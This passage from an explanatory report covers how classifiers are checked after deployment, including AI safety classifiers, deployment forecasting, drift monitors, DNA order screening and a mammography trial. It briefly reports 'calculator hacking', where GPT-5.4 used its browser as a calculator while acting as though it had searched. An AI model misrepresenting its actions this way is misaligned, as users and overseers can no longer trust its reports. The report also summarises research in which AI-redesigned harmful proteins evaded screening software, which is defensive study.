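The number of false alarms can also change a little once the classifier starts blocking. In a silent run, a student whose chemistry question raises a flag still gets an answer and may ask five more that raise flags too. If the classifier had blocked the first question, the student might have given up. Operators should count the users affected as well as the flags.

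### A pilot that found no guns

A pilot can measure false alarms well and still provide no information about the harm it was meant to detect. In summer 2024, New York City's police tested Evolv weapons scanners at 20 subway stations for 30 days and reported 2,749 scans, 118 false alarms, 12 knives and no guns. Officers acted on the alarms, but the same problem arises in a silent run.

False alarms occurred in 4.3% of scans, with a 95% interval from 3.6% to 5.1%. At that rate, an entrance that 20,000 people use each day would have roughly 860 false alarms daily.

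Recall for guns is the number of guns caught divided by the number carried through the scanners. The scanners caught none, and nobody knows how many were carried through. A perfect scanner would have produced this record if no passenger had a gun, and so would a scanner that could not detect guns at all. We can't infer recall for guns from the knives caught, because a scanner may respond differently to knives and guns, and nobody counted the knives it missed.

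The police could have measured recall by sending officers through with unloaded guns carried in various ways. Similarly, if a chat service's silent run finds no weapons requests, the operator would have to plant some to measure recall.

### Flag rates of 0.05% and 0.38%

Anthropic ran its 2026 production system silently on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The first stage, a probe, passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage for a closer check, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05% of queries. Cunningham and colleagues compare this rate with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported for the first Constitutional Classifiers, which suggests a fall of 87%.

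The two figures measure different things. The 0.38% is the increase in refusals when Sharma and colleagues added the classifiers to a model that already refused some requests. It comes from a random sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals, and the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.24% to 0.59% because of sampling error alone. The rate is per conversation, and a conversation may contain several queries. Those classifiers covered only chemical weapons, while the 2026 system also covered biological, radiological and nuclear ones.

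Other figures in the two papers give quite different comparisons:

| System | Share of live traffic | How the team measured it |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 classifiers, chemical weapons only | 0.38% | Added refusals in 5,000 conversations |
| 2025 classifiers, wider weapons rules | About 1.74% | Claude.ai traffic |
| Older design, rebuilt for the 2026 study | 0.073% | First week in use |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | First week in use |
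| Two-stage system | 0.036% | First week in use |
| Production system | 0.050% | Month-long silent run |

The rebuilt older design is probably the fairest comparison, because the same team trained it for the same range of weapons. The production system's flag rate is about a third lower than that design's. It is higher than the rates of the two systems in between, but the production system needs far less computing power than either. All these comparisons are rough, because the systems protected different models at different times.

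The teams also set their thresholds differently. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for their two classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits on false positives. On WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, the pair could add at most 0.5 percentage points of false positives on conversations with several turns, and its false positive rate on single questions could be at most 5%. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, it could add at most five percentage points.

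Cunningham and colleagues set both the older design and the exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a set of public chats. That rate was a usable forecast of how often each would refuse live inputs, although the older design's live refusal rate was about twice that of the exchange classifier. The paper does not explain how the team set the production system's threshold.

A flag rate also doesn't show how many flags were correct, since flagging one query in 2,000 at random would give the same 0.05%. At that rate, a million queries produce 500 flags. All 500 could be mistakes, or 100 could be harmful requests and 400 mistakes. The paper reports no labelled sample that would distinguish these cases.

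If the operator knows the base rate of harmful queries, the flag rate sets an upper limit on recall. If 0.1% of queries were harmful, a classifier that flagged 0.05% of all queries could catch at most half of the harmful ones. If only 0.01% were harmful, its recall could be anywhere from zero to 100%.

An overall rate also doesn't show whether the flags fall mainly on one subject or group of users. Both teams saw signs of this. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals rose more for chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than their other classifiers did.

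### Forecasts that OpenAI checked after release

Writing down an expected flag rate is only useful if someone later checks it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) did both for a related problem, predicting how often a new language model will misbehave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, they took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They used an automatic grader to count the bad replies and took that count as their forecast. After release, they ran the same grader on the new model's real conversations.

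The study forecasts a model's behavior rather than a classifier's errors, so its accuracy figures do not apply to classifiers. Its design still applies, because the team fixed the predictions, the measuring procedure and the scoring rule before any member looked at the results.

The main test covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4. The team registered its forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then improved its simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. The measurement window stayed the same, from 7 to 21 days after release.

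Across this release and two earlier ones that the team analysed in hindsight, 13 types of forbidden content changed in rate by at least half. The method correctly predicted the direction of change for 12 of them. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before, got 7 right.

The simulation did less well against a simple baseline, which assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat this baseline in 11 of 20 categories, and its average score was slightly worse. The forecasts would have looked much more impressive without this comparison, because predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. However, even a poor forecast can correlate well with the outcome, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others.

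The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. The team forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The team then ran GPT-5.4 through the simulation again on conversations from its own release. Most of the largest errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the simulation and the live system, not from changes in what users asked. If the simulation had matched the live system, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

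Williams and colleagues also found two mistakes in their analysis after seeing the outcomes. One was a copying error that made the simple baseline look worse than it was. Correcting both mistakes weakened the results, and they report the figures for every version. The method's advantage over the usual test was still barely statistically significant, but they warn that it no longer counts as a confirmed prediction.

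A team testing a classifier can copy most of this:

- Replay recent traffic through the frozen classifier and register the expected flag rate for each group of users. Forecasts from OpenAI's recent traffic were off by a factor of 1.75 on average, against 2.44 for forecasts from WildChat.
- Register a simple rival forecast too, such as last month's flag rate.
- After the silent run, replay the same inputs offline and compare the scores with the live ones. The scores should match. If they don't, the two systems are processing inputs differently.
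- Keep the graders and their instructions fixed, and publish corrections next to the original figures.

Fixed graders make the two measurements comparable but not necessarily correct. A grader that misses half of all bad replies will do so both before and after release, so the forecast will still look accurate. The study also provides little evidence about very rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including it.

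### Claude Fable 5 and its broad block on biology

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes how classifiers reroute risky requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, in a step called a fallback. The classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (using a model's answers to train a rival). Anthropic wrote in its launch post that the safeguards would trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average, and that it had tuned them cautiously so it could release the model quickly.

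The same post said that most requests about biology and chemistry would fall back. The average fallback rate is compatible with a near-total block on one subject. Suppose 4% of sessions involve a blocked subject and all of them fall back, while 0.5% of the others fall back by mistake. The overall rate would be only about 4.5%, but a biologist would meet the safeguards in every session, while a novelist would hardly notice them.

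Outside testers found roughly this pattern. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* from DeepLearning.AI, the testing company Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. Another company, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. These rates come from test questions rather than ordinary use, so they do not contradict the 5% claim.

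Some users met blocks that a cautious policy on biology can't explain. *It blocked us at 'hello'*, a news report, describes a complaint from Mike Famulare, a disease modeller at the Gates Foundation. He said that Fable 5 fell back at the start of essentially every session on his account, including one where he had typed only "hello!". A lower threshold seems an unlikely cause. The classifier may have reacted to something else in the input, or there may have been a software fault, and a test on a list of messages could miss either. Other users also filed bug reports, but these can't establish how common the problem was, because people who had no trouble rarely write in.

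Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product management, told Fortune (2026) that the company knew the safeguards would block some benign requests at first. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains why the company chose to block almost all biology queries at launch and narrow the block later. Anthropic's tests suggested that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and such a person can disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. Building a more precise classifier first would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people who never ask about biology.

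The rule of setting a threshold by weighing the harm of misses against the harm of false alarms supports this reasoning up to a point. A miss could be catastrophic, and a false alarm does less harm if it triggers a fallback rather than a refusal, because the user still gets an answer from a capable model. Both are reasons to set a lower threshold.

Critics argue that the burden was larger than the average suggested and fell on the wrong people. In *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, Constantin (2026) reports that benign requests triggered the safeguards and that some sessions stopped mid-task. The block also kept the model from biologists and drug developers, whose work Anthropic itself considers one of AI's greatest opportunities.

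Some critics objected that Fable 5's safeguards at first acted on requests about developing advanced language models without telling the user. The programmer Simon Willison welcomed Anthropic's decision to make these fallbacks visible, but thought it should drop that category of refusals. Anthropic replied that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because attackers can probe them. That is a real drawback, but hidden safeguards also deprive the developer of evidence, because users can't report false positives they can't see.

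The company could not yet separate dangerous biology from the rest, so a broad block was reasonable if the only alternative was to wait. But a single average was a poor way to describe the block, and customers would have learned much more from a flag rate for each subject.

### What the 85% reduction measures

In August 2026, Anthropic announced an update that reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing. Over several weeks, the company had rewritten the classifier's constitution to allow more benign uses, consulted experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology should now mostly get through. Requests that could serve good or harmful ends, such as those in virology, toxicology and molecular design, still fall back, but now to the newer Claude Opus 5.

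The 85% reduction counts all fallbacks, not just false positives. Suppose the old classifier produced 1,000 fallbacks, ten of them for harmful requests, and the new one produces 150. The reduction is 85% whether the new classifier still catches all ten harmful requests or none. In practice, most of the fallbacks that disappeared were probably false positives, because the old block covered nearly everything.

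The announcement says Anthropic verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content, but it does not give recall before and after the update, the number of harmful examples tested, or the hours red-teamers spent on the new version. The launch post reported more than 1,000 hours of outside testing that found no universal jailbreak, but that was for the cybersecurity safeguards in June. A later Anthropic help page about Opus 5 lists biology among the categories with the lowest false positive rates as of September 2026, without giving the rates.

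After the update, some requests get through because the new constitution allows them, and others because the classifier has become better at recognising harmless requests. To separate these effects, testers could run both classifiers on the same inputs and label those inputs under both constitutions.

Running both versions side by side also makes it much easier to look for new misses, because any harmful input that the old classifier caught and the new one misses must be among those that only the old one flagged. Suppose the old version flags 10,000 inputs and the new one no longer flags 8,500 of them. If experts label 3,000 of those 8,500 and find none harmful, the rule of three gives at most about eight new misses. Spreading the same number of labels over all the unflagged inputs in the running example gives a limit of about 990. Anthropic could do this with live data, since it keeps all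 Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to find attacks and false positives. The comparison would not reveal harmful requests that both versions miss.

### Watching for drift

A classifier that passes a silent run can get worse later as users, attackers and the guarded model change. The operator may not notice, because live inputs arrive without labels. Operators therefore commonly monitor the classifier's scores and raise an alarm when their distribution changes.

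Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested such a monitor on four safety classifiers and five kinds of shift, in 800 runs. The monitor compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed set from the start of the run. For every score, it calculates the share of inputs at or below that score in each set, then takes the largest difference between the two shares, which is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. The monitor raises an alarm if this statistic exceeds a limit set in advance.

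The monitor detected 86.8% of the shifts, counting only runs in which it raised no alarm on a matching stream without a shift. With a window of 100 scores, the alarm came an average of about 40 inputs after the shift. The monitor raised a false alarm on 2.0% to 9.5% of streams without a shift, depending on the classifier. On more varied traffic like that of a real service, false alarms were 5.4 times as common unless Leong reset the limit using similar traffic.

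These results are for very large shifts, from benign prompts to mostly harmful ones, and Leong notes that the test measures whether the monitor detects a change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. If harmful inputs in the running example rose from 100 to 1,000 per million, the statistic would change by at most 0.09 percentage points. A single input in a window of 100 can change it by a full point, so the monitor could not detect the increase. It also could not detect a new attack that gets the same low scores as benign inputs, however common the attack became.

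Score monitors are therefore better at detecting broad changes, such as a software fault, a new group of users or a change in how the service formats inputs, but an alarm doesn't show whether the classifier has become less accurate. If the flag rate in the running example rose from 1.0% to 1.5% overnight, the cause could be an attack or a school chemistry assignment, and someone would have to read a sample of the flagged inputs to find out. Operators can also send a fixed set of known harmful inputs through the live system every day. This detects faults quickly but doesn't detect new kinds of attack.

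### Retesting after retraining

Operators usually respond to new attacks by retraining. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a largely automatic version of this at Sangfor, a security company that employs some of them. After staff confirm a new type of attack or harm, language models write about 4,000 harmful and benign training examples based on it. The system then retrains the classifier and checks the new version for remaining weaknesses before release. An update takes 16 to 24 hours and about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. Over two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without people taking over.

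Part of the system looks for harms that nobody has named yet. It picks out conversations unlike anything in the training data, groups similar ones, and passes a group to staff once it contains at least 30 conversations. This suits a service where each new problem shows up in many conversations. A harm that appears five times a month might never form a large enough group, so the company would depend on customers or its own experts to find it.

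Earlier results may not apply to a retrained classifier. Its scores may have shifted, so the old threshold can produce a different flag rate. Training on one kind of attack can also change how the classifier treats innocent messages on the same subject. Ming and colleagues try to prevent this by including benign examples that closely resemble the harmful ones. Tuzhykov saw the false positive rate rise by 0.9 percentage points between two releases of the text-safety service. In the running example, the same rise would add about 9,000 false flags a day.

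The attacks that prompted the retraining are no longer a fair test either, because the classifier has trained on them or on close copies. Testers need new examples of the same kind of attack, and a set of older attacks to check that the classifier still catches them. Cunningham and colleagues add that developers who rely only on synthetic tests can overfit to them, and recommend regular human red-teaming.

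A full retest takes too long to repeat for every daily update. Anthropic's silent run lasted a month, and in that time Sangfor's system could have replaced its classifier many times. A service with a million inputs a day can at least run each new version silently beside the old one for a day. That is long enough to detect a jump in false flags and to label a sample of the inputs on which the two versions disagree. The developers can then do longer silent runs and new red-teaming at fixed intervals, and sooner if they change the policy or the underlying model.

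## Testing predictions in the laboratory

Reviewers label live inputs by reading them, and even careful readers make mistakes. If a classifier predicts a physical property, such as whether a compound is toxic, researchers can check its predictions by experiment. They record the frozen classifier's predictions for items that nobody has tested, and then test some of the items.

### Which items to test

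A laboratory test can take days, so researchers can rarely test everything. They usually start with the highest-ranked items, which are the most likely to be positive. Like reviewing only the flagged inputs in live traffic, this measures precision but not recall.

Suppose a classifier flags 100 of 10,000 compounds as toxic, and 60 of them turn out to be. Its precision is 60%. Its recall is 100% if the other 9,900 compounds are all harmless, but only 17% if 3% of them are toxic. Testing a random 100 of the unflagged compounds and finding none toxic would barely exclude that 3% rate. To show that recall is at least 80%, the researchers would have to rule out more than 15 missed toxic compounds, which takes about 1,700 random tests with no toxic results.

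Some researchers also test the lowest-ranked items. The classifier is most confident that these are negative, so misses should be rarest among them, and a good result there is little evidence about the items in the middle. Testing a random sample of the whole collection covers the middle too, and shows how often researchers would find a positive without the classifier.

The person who reads the results should not know the predictions, because borderline results call for judgement. Code numbers on the samples don't hide the predictions if the laboratory receives only predicted positives, so researchers should include some predicted negatives, as reviewers do with live inputs.

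Each batch also needs controls, such as a compound known to be toxic, one known to be harmless, and the solvent alone. If the toxic control has no effect, the test has failed, and the other negative results in the batch are not evidence that those compounds are harmless. Researchers should decide in advance how many items to test and what counts as a positive result. About 100 tests are enough to measure precision to within ten percentage points.

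### An antibiotic search that tested both ends of the ranking

Stokes, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *A deep learning approach to antibiotic discovery*, used this design to look for useful compounds instead of harmful ones. They tested 2,560 drugs and natural products on the bacterium *E. coli* and found 120 that stopped it growing. After removing duplicates, they trained a neural network on the remaining 2,335 molecules to predict this effect from a molecule's structure. The network's AUC on test data averaged 0.896 over six trials.

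They then scored three other collections of molecules and tested some from each in the laboratory.

| Collection | Molecules tested | Active |
|---|---|---|
| Drug Repurposing Hub (6,111 molecules), highest scores | 99 | 51 (52%) |
| Drug Repurposing Hub, lowest scores | 63 | 2 (3%) |
| Anti-tuberculosis library (9,997 molecules), highest scores | 200 | 0 |
| Anti-tuberculosis library, lowest scores | 100 | 0 |
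| Part of the ZINC15 database (107 million molecules), selected high scores | 23 | 8 (35%) |

The first collection, in which 51 of 99 molecules were active, provides the best evidence. The 95% Wilson interval for precision is 42% to 61%. Only about 5% of the molecules in the original screen were active, so the network seems to have made finding an active molecule roughly ten times as likely. That comparison is rough because nobody tested a random sample from the Hub. Among the lowest-ranked molecules, the interval for the share that were active is 0.9% to 11%, so the network clearly separated the two ends of its ranking.

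The experiment still can't show what share of the Hub's active molecules the network found. If 4,000 untested molecules lay between the two groups and 1% of them were active, the top 99 would contain about 55% of all the active molecules. That share would fall to about 20% if 5% of the untested molecules were active. Testing a few hundred molecules chosen at random from the middle would have narrowed this range considerably.

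The anti-tuberculosis library contained molecules very unlike those the network had learned from, and the highest score it gave any of them was about 0.37, compared with 0.97 in the Hub. Stokes and colleagues therefore expected to find no active molecules among the 300 they tested, and found none. This is good evidence that the low scores were right, but, as with the subway scanners that found no guns, it doesn't show whether the network would recognise an active molecule of this kind. The result also shows why researchers should define a flag by score rather than rank. If the top 200 molecules count as flagged, precision in this library is 0%, but a threshold of 0.8 would have flagged nothing.

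In the ZINC15 database, 3,260 molecules scored above 0.8. Stokes and colleagues searched these for molecules unlike any known antibiotic and tested the 23 they could obtain. The proportion that were active is uncertain, with an interval from 19% to 55%, and is not directly comparable with the result for the Hub. The network had learned to predict effects on *E. coli*, but in this test a molecule counted as active if it inhibited any of five species of bacteria, which gave it more chances to succeed.

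Stokes and colleagues also retrained the network between collections, adding the laboratory results from each one to the training data before scoring the next. This makes sense in a search for drugs, but it means the three experiments tested three different versions of the network, and the AUC of 0.896 applies only to the original.

One of the 51 active molecules from the Hub, which the team named halicin, cleared infections in mice. The network had ranked it 89th, while one of five rival models ranked it 61st and the other four ranked it between 273rd and 1,987th. Stokes and colleagues take this as evidence for their type of network, but the evidence is weak because halicin entered the comparison only after their network had ranked it in the top 99. The rival models may have ranked other active molecules higher, and nobody tested the molecules at the top of their lists. A fair comparison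 would test the highest-ranked molecules from each model.

A drug search can succeed without anyone knowing its recall, because one good antibiotic is valuable even if the network missed a hundred others. But judging a classifier for harmful items requires knowing its recall, because the harm comes from the items it misses.

### Predicting which chemicals damage DNA

In the Ames test, researchers expose several strains of bacteria to a chemical and count the colonies that mutate. Chemicals that cause mutations may cause cancer, so regulators use the test as an early check. Researchers have written many programs to predict its result from a chemical's structure.

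Honma, Kitazawa and colleagues (2020), in *Screening for Ames mutagenicity of food flavor chemicals by (quantitative) structure-activity relationship*, ran two such programs, Derek Nexus and CASE Ultra, on 3,942 food flavourings. Both programs flagged 75 of them, only one of the two flagged 292, and neither flagged the other 3,575. Ames results were already known for 22 of the 75. The team chose ten of the other 53 according to availability and had them tested, and nine were positive.

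This supports high precision for chemicals that both programs flag, although the 95% interval for nine out of ten is 60% to 98%. One of the nine was borderline. It fell short of the usual criterion of twice as many mutant colonies as the control, but counted as positive because the effect was reproducible and grew with the dose. That is a sensible reading, but such judgements should be made without knowing the predictions.

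Honma and colleagues call the absence of mutagens among the 3,575 unflagged chemicals "credible", partly because flavourings are small, simple molecules. They may be right, but they tested none of the 3,575, so their experiment can't support this claim. If 2% of those chemicals cause mutations, the programs missed about 72 mutagens, which is nearly the number of chemicals that both programs flagged.

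*Development of a new quantitative structure–activity relationship model for predicting Ames mutagenicity* gives some idea of how many positives the two programs miss. It compares predictions from newer versions of the programs with the known Ames results for 406 flavourings, of which 44 were positive. Each program caught 31 of the 44, a recall of 70.5%. Together they could catch more, since one may catch a chemical that the other misses.

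The difference between precision and recall can be much larger. *A local QSAR model based on the stability of nitrenium ions* tested the program Derek Nexus on aromatic amines, a group of industrial chemicals, using compounds that were absent from the known databases and training sets. Precision was 85.7%, but recall was only 35.3%. Researchers who tested only the flagged compounds would have thought the program excellent, although it missed nearly two thirds of the mutagens. Precision was high partly because mutagens were common in the sample. The published rates imply that they made up about 60% of the compounds. If only 15% had been mutagens, the same error rates would have given a precision of about 41%.

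A much larger blinded test avoided these problems by including every chemical, whether or not a program flagged it. *Progress in Predicting Ames Test Outcomes from Chemical Structures* describes how a Japanese government institute drew on unpublished Ames results for 12,140 chemicals. Twelve suppliers entered 17 programs in three rounds between 2014 and 2017. They submitted their predictions without seeing the results, which the institute then used to score them. *An assessment of mutagenicity of chemical substances by (quantitative) structure–activity relationship* gives the averages:

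| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 3,902 | 3,829 | 4,409 |
| Recall | 57% | 58% | 57% |
| False positive rate | 22% | 16% | 20% |
| Precision | 31% | 41% | 35% |
| Accuracy | 75% | 80% | 77% |

The Ames results already existed, so the test was not strictly prospective, but the suppliers could not fit their programs to answers they had never seen. Results also varied widely around the averages, with recall ranging from 32% to 68% in the third round.

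Average recall hardly changed over the three rounds, but each round used different chemicals, so the averages can't settle whether all the programs improved considerably, as the assessment concludes. The best accuracy was about 80%, which the assessment notes is nearly as high as the rate at which laboratories reproduce one another's Ames results. Disagreement between laboratories does limit the score that even a perfect program could achieve. But about 85% of new industrial chemicals are negative, according to Honma and colleagues, so a program that called every chemical harmless would have had a higher accuracy than the average program in any round.

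Results from cross-validation can look far better. *SAR Modeling to Predict Ames Mutagenicity Across Different Salmonella typhimurium Strains* reports a cross-validated score of 0.960, on a scale where 1 is perfect, for predicting whether a chemical causes mutations. The blinded test used a different model and different chemicals, so the gap between the two results doesn't measure a fall in performance. The model's cross-validated score for one bacterial strain was a perfect 1.000, but the data contained only three positive chemicals, and catching all three is compatible with a recall as low as 44%.

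### Screening DNA orders for redesigned proteins

*Beyond sequence similarity* explains that most software for screening DNA orders compares each order with a list of known sequences of concern, chosen mainly by the organism they come from. Resemblance is only a rough guide to danger, so the software can needlessly flag some sequences, as with the routine *Francisella* genes, and miss hazardous ones that resemble nothing on the list.

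Records of real orders are little help in measuring recall. James Diggans of the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience, quoted in Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*, said that "close to zero" people have tried to produce malicious proteins. Testers therefore have to create their own positive examples.

Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues tested DNA screening tools on computers in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, and *Science* published their study in October 2025. They used AI design tools to produce about 76,000 altered versions of 72 harmful proteins and checked whether several screening tools would flag the corresponding DNA. The screening tools flagged nearly all the original proteins, but some missed many of the altered ones. Developers patched the software during the project, and by the end the tools detected an average of 97%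 of the designs that seemed most likely to still work.

The 97% is an average over several tools, but a DNA company that relies on one of them needs the figure for that tool. The average also applies to the kind of design the developers had written the patches for, so it could be lower for designs made with a new method.

A more serious limitation is that nobody made the proteins. The team used computed measures to judge which designs were likely to work, so the 97% is the share of these designs that the software flagged, not its recall for proteins known to be dangerous. Suppose 1,000 designs pass the computed check and the software flags 970 of them, but only 50 of the 1,000 would really work. Recall for working proteins would be 40% if all 30 missed designs were among those 50, and 100% if none were. Only experiments on the proteins could determine the true figure.

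### Experiments with harmless proteins

In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) used AI tools to redesign harmless proteins that stood in for dangerous ones. They then made the new versions in the laboratory and measured whether they kept their activity. They found that a redesigned protein could lose the original's activity even when its predicted shape, which many computational checks rely on, was similar to the original's.

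They concluded that current AI design systems could not yet reliably rewrite a protein so that it kept its activity and escaped detection. This is reassuring, and it suggests that some of the designs the screening software missed would have been harmless. It also means that a predicted shape similar to a dangerous protein's is a poor basis for labelling a design dangerous, so recall measured against such labels should be treated with caution.

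The word "reliably" matters because a method that usually fails can still succeed occasionally. A preprint of the study, *Experimental evaluation of AI-driven protein design risks using safe biological proxies*, also limits the conclusion to common design tools in use in early 2024. Newer tools need new experiments, which Ikonomova and colleagues warn take a lot of time, skill and money.

### What stand-ins can and cannot support

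The most important predictions are the hardest to test, because researchers can't simply make the dangerous proteins and see which ones work. A working toxin could injure people in the laboratory or escape from it, and making one just to check a prediction would often be illegal.

Chemistry has a milder version of this problem. *Guidelines for the assessment and control of mutagenic impurities in pharmaceuticals* explains that researchers often can't isolate or make enough of a drug impurity to test it, so they rely on programs that predict the Ames result. The chemicals they can test may therefore differ from those for which they need predictions. The ten flavourings may differ in the same way, because Honma and colleagues chose ones they could obtain.

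Stand-ins are good for testing the steps of an argument that don't depend on the protein being dangerous. If a computed check can't tell working versions of harmless proteins from broken ones, there is no good reason to trust it for toxins until someone shows that toxins are different. Stand-ins can also show whether a newer design tool produces working proteins more often than an older one, if both redesign the same proteins.

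Tests on harmless stand-in proteins are much weaker evidence about how often a particular dangerous protein would survive redesign. Some proteins tolerate changes better than others, and researchers may prefer stand-ins that are well studied and easy to measure. Testing more designs of the same few proteins doesn't solve this. If researchers test 500 redesigned versions of five harmless proteins and none work, the result still covers only five independent proteins. By the exact formula behind the rule of three, up to 45% of proteins of the same kind could still work after redesign. Even that limit assumes that the five are a fair sample of the dangerous ones.

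If an AI tool can redesign harmless proteins so that they still work, DNA companies have a good reason to strengthen their screening at once. A failure is a weaker reason to relax screening, because the tool might do better with a protein nobody tested.

The measured outcome can also be a stand-in for the harm itself. To make someone ill, a protein needs other properties besides the activity measured in a test tube. Similarly, the Ames test measures mutations in bacteria, so a classifier that predicts its results perfectly could still be wrong about cancer. Honma and colleagues say that the chemicals need further testing in living animals. They suspect that the borderline flavouring may have a stronger effect in the body, where the enzymes that could make it harmful are more active.

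Researchers can make a stand-in experiment more informative by choosing several proteins of different types before they see any results and reporting each one separately. They should test the unaltered protein alongside the new versions, because if the original shows no activity either, the experiment has failed. They should also add the harmless originals to the screening software's list of sequences to catch, then run the software on the same designs they make in the laboratory.

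That last step matters because researchers can find the share of designs that both work and escape detection only by counting them. Multiplying results from separate experiments gives the right share only if a design's chance of working is unrelated to its chance of escaping. If software misses 3% of designs and 10% of designs work, multiplying the two gives 0.3%. But a design that differs more from the original is probably harder to recognise and also less likely to work, in which case the true share would be below 0.3%.

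## Controlled trials of a classifier in use

A controlled trial tests the whole system, including the staff, by comparing what happens to people when the classifier is in use with what happens to similar people without it. A laboratory experiment can show whether a prediction was right, but not whether anyone would act on it. For example, a nurse may ignore a correct alert, or may already be treating the patient when it arrives.

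Without that comparison, outcomes are hard to interpret. If 15% of the patients flagged by a sepsis alert die, the alert may have saved many of the others or none of them, depending on how many would have died without it.

### Four designs and the bias each leaves

In a paired-reader study, researchers compare decisions about the same cases with and without the classifier. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) cites two such studies, with a total of 71,534 women in Sweden and Hungary. One radiologist plus AI found 4% to 5% more cancers than two radiologists without it. Since both methods judge the same scans, a difference in results can't come from one group of women being sicker. But each woman receives only one course of care, so researchers can't compare what happens to her later under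 each method. Radiologists may also read differently if they know software is checking the same scans.

A before-and-after study compares results before and after the classifier's introduction. *The impact of a multifaceted intervention including sepsis electronic alert system* reports that the odds of death among sepsis patients fell by 29% after a hospital introduced an alert and a response team. But staff were also identifying milder cases by then, which can lower the death rate without saving anyone. Suppose a hospital diagnoses 100 patients with sepsis and 20 die. With an alert, it also diagnoses 50 patients with mild sepsis, two of whom die, as they would have done anyway. The death rate falls from 20% to 15%, and the odds of death fall by 31%. The study adjusted for differences between the patients, but adjustment can only account for differences that were recorded. Other improvements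 in care over the same years can also look like an effect of the alert.

In a cluster trial, researchers randomly assign whole wards or hospitals. This suits alerts, because if researchers assigned individual patients instead, staff would apply what they learned from the alerts to patients in the comparison group. But a trial with few clusters can easily end up with sicker patients in one arm, and staff know which arm they are in. In a stepped-wedge trial, every cluster starts without the classifier and switches to it in random order. Because the periods with the classifier come later on average, researchers have to adjust for anything else that changed over time.

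Individual randomisation balances the two groups best. Its main weakness is that the same staff often deal with both groups and may carry habits from one to the other, which can hide part of the classifier's effect.

### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomised individual women in Sweden's national screening programme. Cancer is rare in such a programme, with about five cases found per 1,000 women screened. Two radiologists normally read each scan.

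Between April 2021 and December 2022, 106,106 women came for screening at four sites, and 172 declined to take part. A computer assigned the rest to one of two arms after their scans, so neither the women nor the staff taking the images could influence the choice. In the AI arm, a program called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored below 10, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and, after a first look, turn on marks around suspicious areas. In the other arm, two radiologists read every scan without AI. The same 16 radiologists worked in both arms and rolled a die before each session to decide which arm to read.

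The table combines results from Hernström and colleagues with the final results from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The counts of interval cancers (those diagnosed between screening rounds) come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
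| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Share of those called back who had cancer | 30.5% | 25.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The AI arm found 29% more cancers per woman screened (95% interval 9% to 51%), with almost the same number of false positives and 44% fewer readings. The 44% reduction is in readings, not hours, and a programme that already uses one radiologist per scan would not see this reduction.

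These results measure the radiologists and the software working together. The software gave 3,800 scans the top score of 10, but the radiologists called back only 1,110 women in the whole arm. They had instructions to call back women whose scans were in the riskiest 1% unless the finding was obviously false, yet they called back only 39% of these women. A clinic that let the software alone decide whom to call back would have had far more false positives.

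### Cancers between screening rounds as a count of misses

Nobody can test every woman with a normal scan for cancer, but a missed cancer often causes symptoms later, and doctors then diagnose it as an interval cancer. Researchers can therefore count interval cancers as misses without re-reading the 100,000 or so normal scans. Adding the 82 interval cancers to the 338 found at screening gives the AI arm a sensitivity of 338 out of 420.

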